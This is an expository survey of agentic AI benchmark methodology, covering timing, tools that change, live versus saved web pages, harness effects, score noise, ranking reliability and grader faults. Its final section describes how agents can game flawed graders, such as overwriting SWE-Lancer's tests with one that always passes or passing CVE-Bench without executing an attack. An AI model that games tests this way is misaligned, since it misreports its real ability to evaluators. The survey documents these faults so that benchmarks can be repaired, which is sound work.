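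Instant mode is the better test of whether a model can work out what to do and when, but its deadlines are less realistic because a model could think for an hour and still be on time. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) makes a similar point about games that pause while the model responds. Scores on these games may not predict how well the model plays when the game keeps running, so the paper's benchmark runs the same agent on the same tasks under different timing conditions. Reporting scores both with and without response time counted, as Gaia2 does for its Time tasks, shows how much an agent's score drops because it is slow.

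### Making the changes repeatable

Chance events can also give two models different tasks, as when a fare rises during one model's run but not during the other's. ARE avoids this by running deterministically from a fixed starting state and a random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in advance. The same events then occur at the same simulated times in every run.

The same timed change can affect two agents differently. If a fare rises after two minutes, a fast agent may already have booked, while a slow one has to start comparing fares again. This is realistic, but it makes the task's difficulty depend on the agent's speed.

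Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, tie events to the agent's progress instead. Their travel-planning tasks take five to eight steps, and the agent has to reach the goal at the lowest total cost. It can use a separate tool for each step or composite tools that cover several steps at once. A composite tool costs about as much as the tools it replaces, with a small random difference, so many routes have similar totals. In the static mode nothing changes. In the dynamic mode, one of four things happens partway through:

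- A tool stops being available, and a message says so.
- The user announces a different preference.
- The costs of the tools change without an announcement.
- Some composite tools disappear without an announcement.

The initial costs are the same in both modes, and any agent that follows the cheapest route meets the same events at the same points. Qian and colleagues can therefore attribute a drop in score to the change with more confidence than they could by comparing Gaia2's Execution and Adaptability sets. However, CostBench has no time pressure, and its designers chose all the disruptions in advance.

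On five-step tasks with no changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest route 95.5% of the time. On eight-step tasks, that fell to 74.8%, although it still completed about 92% of them by some route. Changing the costs partway through lowered its rate on the five-step tasks by around 20 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version of the cost change, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time. Making a tool unavailable lowered the two models' rates by only about 5 to 10 points, even though it changed the best route more than the cost changes did.

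Qian and colleagues suggest that cost changes are harder because the model must first detect them. That may be part of the explanation, but composite tools also disappear without an announcement, and the effect of losing them was small and inconsistent. When a tool disappears, the model has fewer routes to compare, whereas when costs change, it must add up all the remaining routes again. In the static mode, models did better when costs differed more, which also suggests that comparing similar totals is a large part of the difficulty. Some of the fall in performance could therefore come from arithmetic errors by a model that noticed the change and knew what to do.

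### Tools that change between versions

CostBench changes the tools during a task, while other suites change them only between attempts. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 123 MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol), which had 1,272 tools in all. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code in rounds, each applying one of 11 kinds of change they had seen in real servers, such as adding a tool, merging functions or rewording a description. Automatic tests checked that the tools still worked.

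The 201 tasks stay the same across versions. The agent always gets the right servers, so it can't fail by choosing the wrong ones. A judging model gives the agent a score from 1 to 10 for how well it fulfilled the task.

| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
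| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The three strongest models scored almost the same on the original tools, but their scores clearly differed after five rounds. Llama did badly on every version, so its stable score is not evidence of adaptability.

Liu and colleagues classified the errors made by the three strongest models. Planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while wrong tool choices and invalid calls hardly increased. They conclude that the changes disrupted previously stable workflows. But each attempt starts with an empty history, so the agent had no earlier workflow to disrupt, except for anything the model had learned about these tools in training. Scores may have fallen only because the new tools were harder to use. Adding tools lowered scores the most (−0.96 points), followed by merging functions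 (−0.90) and rewording descriptions (−0.81), while removing tools or parameters made little difference.

The tasks may also favor the original versions, because Liu and colleagues wrote them for those versions and kept only the ones that could be solved with the original tools. A test with real older versions of the servers fits this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the older versions than on the current ones, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. If growing complexity were the only problem, both models should have scored higher on the older tools, which are generally simpler.

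One of their examples shows how hard it is to classify these errors. The task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, the agent searched by city and got every train. According to the new description, the agent could look up station codes with another tool. It did, then searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. The agent could have inferred that large cities have several stations, but the new description also steered it towards the worse search.

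Δτ-Bench comes closer to testing adaptation. Its large catalogue of tools has six successive versions. Between versions, a generator renames, splits or merges tools, while the user's goal and the required database changes stay the same. Every original function remains available in some form. Some tool descriptions become incomplete or out of date, so the agent can't always rely on them.

Qiao and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-V3.2 more and more help to find out what held it back. Success rose when they limited the search to the right subject area, and was highest when they supplied only the relevant tools from the current version. Adding the complete sequence of tools to call brought no further improvement. This suggests that the model struggled mainly with finding valid tools and using them correctly, rather than with deciding on their order.

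They also tested agents that carry lessons over from earlier tasks. All four methods for writing such lessons raised success on the first version of the tools. By the third version, an agent using one of them, AutoSkill, did worse than an agent without any lessons. Old lessons can be less harmful when they are stored differently. With another storage method, GPT-5.5 averaged 39.6% when it kept the lessons from the first version unchanged and 40.8% when it updated them. How much outdated lessons hurt performance thus depends a lot on how the harness stores them and presents them to the model.

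Both suites require every new version to work, so their agents never have to cope with a tool that has stopped working. Such failures are very common. When Liu and colleagues checked real servers every week, the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

### The live web and frozen copies

In many research tasks, the agent uses the open web, where benchmark designers can't control what changes. Two models tested a month apart may get different search results and pages. Repeating the test won't show which model is better if the evidence has since disappeared.

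Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter using *UniACE*, a framework that runs different benchmarks with one common harness and can replace the live web with saved pages. To build the saved collection, they downloaded the official reference sources for each task and checked the contents by hand. They then ran the same models with the same harness on the live web and on the saved pages, using BFCL's web-search tasks and the research tasks of MultiAgentBench, a suite for groups of cooperating agents. The last two columns show how many thousands of tokens the model processed per task.

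| Tasks | Model | Score, live | Score, saved | Text, live | Text, saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126.9 | 16.9 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141.5 | 51.7 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181.3 | 184.4 |

All four scores were higher with saved pages than on the live web, by 7 to 38 points. Using saved pages narrowed Gemini's lead over Qwen on BFCL from 46.5 points to 19.5, but widened GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama on the research tasks from 4 points to 35. Because the live web lowers scores by different amounts, adding a fixed number of points to each score wouldn't correct for it.

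In the trajectories, Zhu and colleagues found three reasons for failures on the live web. Some reference pages had become unavailable, some sites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text, and other pages had so many advertisements and menus that they used up the model's token budget. In the first two cases, the model may never have had the information it needed, so its failure is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Finding the relevant passage in a cluttered page is a different skill from drawing conclusions from it.

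Zhu and colleagues warn that the unstable web may not explain the whole difference, because the saved collection also changes what the agent can find and how it searches. A collection built from the reference sources contains few misleading pages, so the agent rarely has to decide which source to trust. Qwen processed less than a seventh as much text with saved pages, which suggests that much of its gain came from cleaner material. GPT-4o mini more than doubled its score while processing about the same amount of text in both settings, so less text can't explain its gain.

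Saved pages therefore work well for testing whether a model can draw the right conclusions from good sources, and they give every model the same evidence. They are a poor guide to how well an agent would do research on the open web, where much of the work is finding and judging sources. A larger frozen collection that included irrelevant and unreliable pages would test more of that work and remain repeatable, but it couldn't show whether an agent notices that a page has changed since its last visit.

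## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the harness

Zhu and colleagues ran every model in the same harness in their test of live and saved web pages, but published scores for different models usually come from different harnesses. How much this matters depends on how much a harness can change a score, and studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about that.

### What a harness decides

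A harness determines what the model reads, how it calls tools, what happens after an error, what it remembers and when it has to stop. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tests some of these factors separately, using a small harness whose parts can be switched off one at a time. It runs two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks cover clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, clinical data processing, and administrative work on simulated hospital websites. Scores range from 0 to 1.

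When a run's history approached the 65,536-token limit, the harness normally had the model summarise the older part. Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs on the hospital websites, and Qwen's score there fell from 0.44 to 0.05. Switching off the summaries made almost no difference on the clinical calculations.

The harness also gave the model a tool for writing down a plan and displayed the plan on every turn. When Wang and colleagues removed this feature, GPT-OSS stopped after a median of 63 turns on the websites instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen's website score did not change.

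In a third experiment, the models had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate function, instead of being given a list of all the tools. Both models tended to find the right tool and then call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. Qwen made this mistake in 95 of 96 runs on the clinical calculations. It scored the same as before but used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS scored lower on all four kinds of task.

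Models from different developers also work best with different tools and prompts. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found this when they built one harness for many model families (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). GPT models edit code best with a particular patch format. Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better when the harness split that tool into several simpler ones. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls helped Claude models by getting them to check things instead of assuming them, but it led Gemini and Grok models to send empty tool calls until they reached the number.

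Some harness faults are invisible to the model. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to change one occurrence of a function call, which the harness silently applies to every match. The model can reason correctly from the information it has and still break the program.

Much of the difference between harnesses comes from whether the agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues also ran five open models in five finished harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. On the calculations and the patient histories, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions the model answered in every harness, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. Those questions may be easier, which would make the harnesses look more alike than they are. Still, a low score in these tests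 often meant that the agent ran out of time or never submitted anything. In the ZeroClaw harness, for example, Qwen hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on the calculations.

### The same model in different harnesses

In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro problems in SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026). Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first- and sixth-placed models in SEAL.

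These figures come from a leaderboard that Morph, a software vendor, compiled from public results, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. For example, cheating, intended or not, may have raised one score more than the other. Gupta and colleagues found that the public SWE-bench Pro containers include later versions of the code, which raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. A harness that makes it easier to look through those versions would produce higher scores.

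Other benchmarks show gaps of similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton, compares harnesses more systematically. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks. On two of them, it compares a specialised harness with a general-purpose one across 12 model settings. The specialised harness did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

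Some of the gaps between harnesses are large. On the 50 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, the specialised harness, and 34% in the general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either harness. But comparing Sonnet's score in the general-purpose harness with GPT-5's score in SWE-agent would make GPT-5 look better.

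On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Testing every model in the same harness doesn't settle which is better here, because either harness favours one company's models. A poor choice of model and harness can also be expensive. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, and their accuracy differed by two points.

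Kapoor and colleagues also compared reasoning settings while keeping the model, harness and benchmark fixed. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract slightly overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, since the 21 include ties. Several of the benchmarks have only about 50 tasks, so a change of a few points could easily be chance. The four models date from 2025, and "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning for the Claude models. But on Gaia2, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting more than doubled its success rate on the Execution tasks. More reasoning sometimes helps agents a lot, but an evaluator can't assume that it will.

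Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a model that thinks for too long before acting may start to assume facts about the environment that it could have checked with a tool.

Results from their own harness provide evidence that large gaps are avoidable. They ran 38 models from seven families in it, adapting it only slightly for each family, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Their harness matched or beat the published score for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. Four of the five exceptions were on SWE-bench Pro, with its leaked code. A careful general harness can therefore score about as well with most models as the harnesses developers used for their published scores. The largest gaps in HAL probably arise because one harness suits the task badly, not because the other has a special advantage.

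### Memory limits, time limits and chance

The same model in the same harness can score differently on different computers. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of resource limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting shut down any container that exceeded the recommendation, even briefly.

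| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The success rate changed no more than chance would explain between the strictest setting and the threefold limit, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 points between the threefold limit and no limit, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory must have let agents solve some tasks in ways that were impossible under the limit. The total gain from the strictest setting to no limit was 6 points.

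One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before the fitting begins. A model can instead write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The choice between these approaches is weak evidence of how well a model reasons, but a tight limit favors models that tend to use the standard library. A generous limit removes that advantage.

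Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where raising it to five times the baseline increased scores by 1.54 points. Segato advises being sceptical of any lead under three points unless both tests used the same documented configuration.

Time limits can matter much more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench and found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. In some harnesses the share was as high as 68%. When the agents were given more time, a 20-point gap between harnesses disappeared with GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

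So most of the apparent difference in quality was a difference in speed, as with GPT-5's missed deadlines in Gaia2. Speed is worth measuring if someone is waiting for the result. But a reader who sees only the original scores would think one harness let the model solve a fifth more of the tasks, when it mostly let the model solve them sooner. When Gupta and colleagues removed both the time and memory limits, scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by roughly 5 to 10% across models.

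Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Segato's method to choose new resource limits that don't affect the results, and in version 4.0 every task has a time limit of eight hours. The strongest models now rarely reach that limit. Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Many papers report an improvement of two or three points, measured from a single run, as progress.

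### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the model does when the models compared are of similar strength. Part of their argument is theoretical. The harness supplies all of the model's input, including any information from earlier steps and any report of a mistake. They compare the harness to the controller of a machine and conclude that reliability over many steps depends on the controller, so a better model can't make up for a bad harness.

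They also tested three models that had nearly equal positions on a public leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three versions of a harness. The minimal version had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the history. The improved version added retries and better context management. The full version also checked the agent's output and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

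| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues define harness variance as the variance of a model's score across harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance of scores across models in the same harness, averaged over the harnesses. In this experiment, the harness variance was 18.48 and the model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

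Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They used Harbor, a software library that runs many benchmarks in a common format, to test eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, and in its developer's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). They fitted a regression that predicts the score from the benchmark, the model and the harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

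The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Harbor's compares ranges and the other compares variances, which are squared quantities. The square root of 7.8 is about 2.8, so the harness effect in the small experiment was about 2.8 times as large as the model effect. In Harbor's study, the model effect was about five times as large as the harness effect. The results still conflict, but the two studies used very different models and harnesses.

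Harbor's eight models range from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6. The other study picked three models because they were hard to tell apart, and chance could account for all of its model variance. If single runs vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, three equally good models would show a variance of about 3.8 in a test of this size, more than the 2.37 observed. The ratio of 7.8 therefore shows little except that the harness made a real difference, while any effect from the choice of model was too small to detect. With even more similar models, the ratio could have been almost any large number.

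The harnesses also differ, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their minimal version bad, whereas Harbor used four working products. Each developer's harness ran only that developer's models, so Harbor's study didn't test combinations such as a Claude model in Codex. Its regression also estimates a single effect for each harness across all 54 benchmarks, so a harness that helps on half of them and hurts equally on the other half would appear to make no difference.

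*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) can help check whether the choice of models explains the disagreement. It ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for partly finished work. Since every model ran in every harness, one can pick different groups of models from the results and calculate, for each group, the average gap between the best and worst harness for each model and the average gap between the best and worst model in each harness.

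| Systems compared | Average gap between harnesses | Average gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models, all seven harnesses | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| The eight strongest models, all seven harnesses | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| The eight strongest models, without the weakest harness | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Three nearly equal models, all seven harnesses | 6.3 | 1.9 |

For three nearly equal models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the harness matters more than three times as much as the model, but for all ten models, the model matters twice as much as the harness. The gap between models is smaller among the three partly because a smaller group nearly always has a smaller range. Yao and colleagues also ran each combination of model and harness only once, so small differences mean little. Still, whether the model or the harness matters more in this experiment depends on which models and harnesses one includes.

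Both claims can therefore be true. Zhang and colleagues limit theirs to models of comparable strength and say the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. Their title is still good advice for readers of leaderboards, because the top models are usually close together. Harbor's result applies to someone choosing between a cheap small model and a frontier model, because a good harness will rarely make up for that difference.

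The medical study's results also depend on which models are included. Across five models and five harnesses, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for another 12%, and chance for 18%. On the patient histories, the harness variance was 0.64 times the model variance with all five models, but 1.45 times with only three of them.

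A harness can change the ranking of models only if it suits some of them better than others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the harness alone accounts for about 88% of the variance, the pairing of harness and model for 10%, and the model alone for 3%. Most of the harness effect was an improvement that all three models shared.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the order of two models changed between two harnesses in six out of nine possible cases. That is not much more than the 4.5 changes one would expect if the models were equally good and chance decided every order. Some of the changes involve score gaps as small as half a point.

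Harness-Bench contains clearer cases of a model being badly matched with a harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, although Goose was the best of the seven harnesses for two other models. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex. Yao and colleagues attribute Qwen's trouble partly to poor compatibility with the tools and partly to runs in which it recovered from a failed call but never resumed the task.

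For most models, however, finding the ideal harness helps little. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model using some of the tasks, then tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. Matching the harness to the model may therefore matter more for finishing the last details of a task than for getting most of it right.

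Their results also suggest that models may depend less on the harness as they improve. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 66.5 and 73.1 depending on the harness. Against this kind of argument, Zhang and colleagues say that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. That shows that developers still find harnesses worth building, but each harness could still make less difference than before. Even for Sol, though, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 percentage points.

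### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

A leaderboard can rank systems very well but rank the models inside them badly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for 22 benchmarks from HAL and Harbor's collection. It used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to estimate how much a test score depends on the person taking the test and how much on the questions, examiners and other conditions.

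For one benchmark, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking is

σ²M / (σ²M + σ²IM/n_i + σ²MA/n_a + σ²e/(n_i n_a))

Each σ² is a variance:

- σ²M is how much the models differ in ability, averaged over tasks and harnesses. This is what the ranking is meant to capture.
- σ²IM is how much models differ in which tasks suit them. It is large if one model is unexpectedly good at some tasks and another at others.
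- σ²MA is how much models differ in which harnesses suit them.
- σ²e is the remaining variation, which includes chance.
- n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of harnesses in which every model runs.

The result is a reliability between 0 and 1. At 1, differences in the scores come entirely from lasting differences between the models, and at 0 the scores contain no information about those differences. The formula omits any effect a harness has equally on all models, because that effect doesn't change their order.

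Suppose that σ²M is 1, σ²IM is 1, σ²MA is 0.5 and σ²e is 3.29. (The last number isn't arbitrary. Hardy and colleagues model passes and failures with a logistic curve, which has a built-in variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.) With 50 tasks and one harness, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 1 / 1.586 ≈ 0.63

With an unlimited number of tasks, the two terms that contain n_i disappear and the reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A benchmark designer could write thousands of new tasks and gain only 0.04. With the original 50 tasks and three harnesses, it is

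1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/3 + 3.29/150) = 1 / 1.209 ≈ 0.83

If a benchmark uses only one harness and that harness happens to suit model A, adding more tasks can't reduce the bias much, because model A has the same advantage on every new task.

For whole systems, the calculation changes because the harness is now part of what the leaderboard is ranking. The general effect of the harness (σ²A) and the pairing (σ²MA) both count as real differences between systems, and only variation between tasks counts as error. If σ²A is 0.5 and harnesses differ in which tasks suit them with a variance of 1, then 50 tasks give

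(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (2 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50) ≈ 0.95

The same scores can thus have a reliability of 0.95 for systems and 0.63 for models.

Real leaderboards show a similar pattern. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for whole systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, where Claude and OpenAI models do better with different harnesses, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

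They also estimated how well two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the order of the models. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web. These estimates are rough because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the ranking could be worthless or moderately informative. A safer conclusion than any of these numbers is that it is hard to learn how models do across harnesses from a leaderboard that has tried only two.

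A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks suit them. This fits Harbor's small average harness effect, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. It also means a failure on one task is weak evidence about the model, even if the model's average score is stable.

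Spreading a given number of tasks over many benchmarks improves the reliability of model rankings across different kinds of agentic work more than adding those tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

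As a check, they compared their adjusted estimates of the models' abilities with the model rankings on four other agentic benchmarks. The estimates agreed with those rankings better than simple average scores did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46), though three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models.

Using several harnesses and benchmarks makes a ranking of models more trustworthy, but the ranking still doesn't measure reasoning alone. In the formula, a model's ability includes everything it brings to every harness, including its knowledge and its skill at writing valid tool calls.

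### One factor behind 54 benchmarks

Harbor's data also show how much the benchmarks overlap. Shi and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of their 16 systems on the 54 benchmarks. This method looks for a few factors that can reproduce most of the scores. A single factor explained most of the variation, as systems that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. Including different harnesses added only one further factor.

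Most of the benchmarks are redundant for ranking these systems. Shi and colleagues picked 12 of them, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Within a benchmark, three well-chosen tasks reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with an average correlation of 0.92.

Scores on FinanceAgent, which tests financial analysis, and LabBench, which tests biology research, were hard to predict from the other benchmarks. Three tasks were enough to nearly reproduce the ranking on WideSearch, a web-search benchmark (0.99), but three tasks matched the ranking less closely on CyberGym, a more varied set of security tasks (0.75). A benchmark's difficulty did not reliably show whether it added information, since some hard benchmarks were easy to predict from the rest and some easy ones were not.

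Reasoning, knowledge and tool calling could be entirely separate skills and still produce one dominant factor, so the analysis doesn't show that agentic benchmarks all measure one general ability, perhaps reasoning. Developers tend to improve many skills at once when they train a larger or newer model, and Harbor's models include small, cheap ones and the best of their time. Similarly, among children between five and fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, so a single factor would explain most of the variation in both.

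One such skill can even improve while another gets worse. The training by Yin and colleagues improved a small model's multi-turn tool use but made it invent more tools. Comparing small and large models would probably not reveal this, because no two of the models would differ only in that training.

The shared factor shows that most of these benchmarks give little separate information about models of very different strength. If a new model scores much higher than an old one on a coding benchmark, it will probably score higher on a customer-service benchmark too. This prediction is much less certain for two frontier models a few points apart. The differences that produce the shared factor are mostly absent between them, while the harness, the time limit and chance can each still change a score by several points.

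## When the grader or the task is at fault

Even when an agent has a suitable harness and plenty of time, its score can be wrong. The agent may complete the task without the skill the benchmark is meant to test, or the grader may misjudge the result. Audits have found such faults in many of the best-known agentic benchmarks.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means the scorer passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. Each condition can fail in two ways, as the example of the flight from Lisbon to Berlin shows.

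| Fault | Condition it breaks | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Task validity | Agents pass without the skill | The right flight is always in the top row |
| Impossible task | Task validity | Agents fail despite the skill | The search tool omits the right flight |
| Lax scorer | Outcome validity | Wrong results pass | The scorer checks only that some booking exists |
| Overly strict scorer | Outcome validity | Correct results fail | The scorer accepts "180.00 EUR" but not "€180" |

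Whether a task is valid depends on which skill the benchmark is meant to test. Booking a flight might be a valid test of handling bookings but not of reasoning, because it also requires correct tool calls and careful copying.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions, plus rules for reporting results, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items and draws on 17 widely used benchmarks. When they applied it to ten of them, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. Eight did not acknowledge their weaknesses. The errors went both ways:

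- OSWorld, which tests computer use, relied on live websites that had since changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.
- KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips, tested them on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points.
- WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstated performance by up to 5.2 points. As ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, recounts, its scorer accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a route that takes 63 minutes.
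- SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100%.

A cheating agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer, but this doesn't show that any published score came from cheating. The OSWorld and KernelBench figures come from attempts by real agents.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. Fixing this and a second fault removed an overestimate of 33 points.

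### The agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Because τ-bench grades mainly by the final state of the database, an agent can pass these tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

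GPT-4o must therefore have changed the database in some cases where it only had to refuse. So these tasks do test whether an agent holds back when a customer asks for a forbidden change. But a pass doesn't show whether the agent understood the policy or just malfunctioned. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be unfair to agents that refuse for the right reasons. It is better to publish the do-nothing agent's score next to the others, or to check that the agent also told the customer why it refused.

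According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Retail tasks can be ambiguous, according to *SABER* (2025), as when a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file.

Sierra's τ³-bench includes more than 75 corrections, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench* page. Some of them came from Amazon and Anthropic. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the new version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left ambiguous passages in the policy unchanged. One passage describes compensation for delays "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 mostly took this to mean that the customer must change or cancel the booking first, and withheld the voucher. The answer key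 was based on the opposite reading, and the models passed only 1 of 24 attempts at the two affected tasks.

Cao identified seven tasks with ambiguities of this kind. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at them and 64.5% at the other airline tasks. Excluding the seven widened its lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The seven might just be harder, but then one would expect a larger drop from the other two models, which each scored roughly five points lower on them than on the rest. With four attempts per task, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

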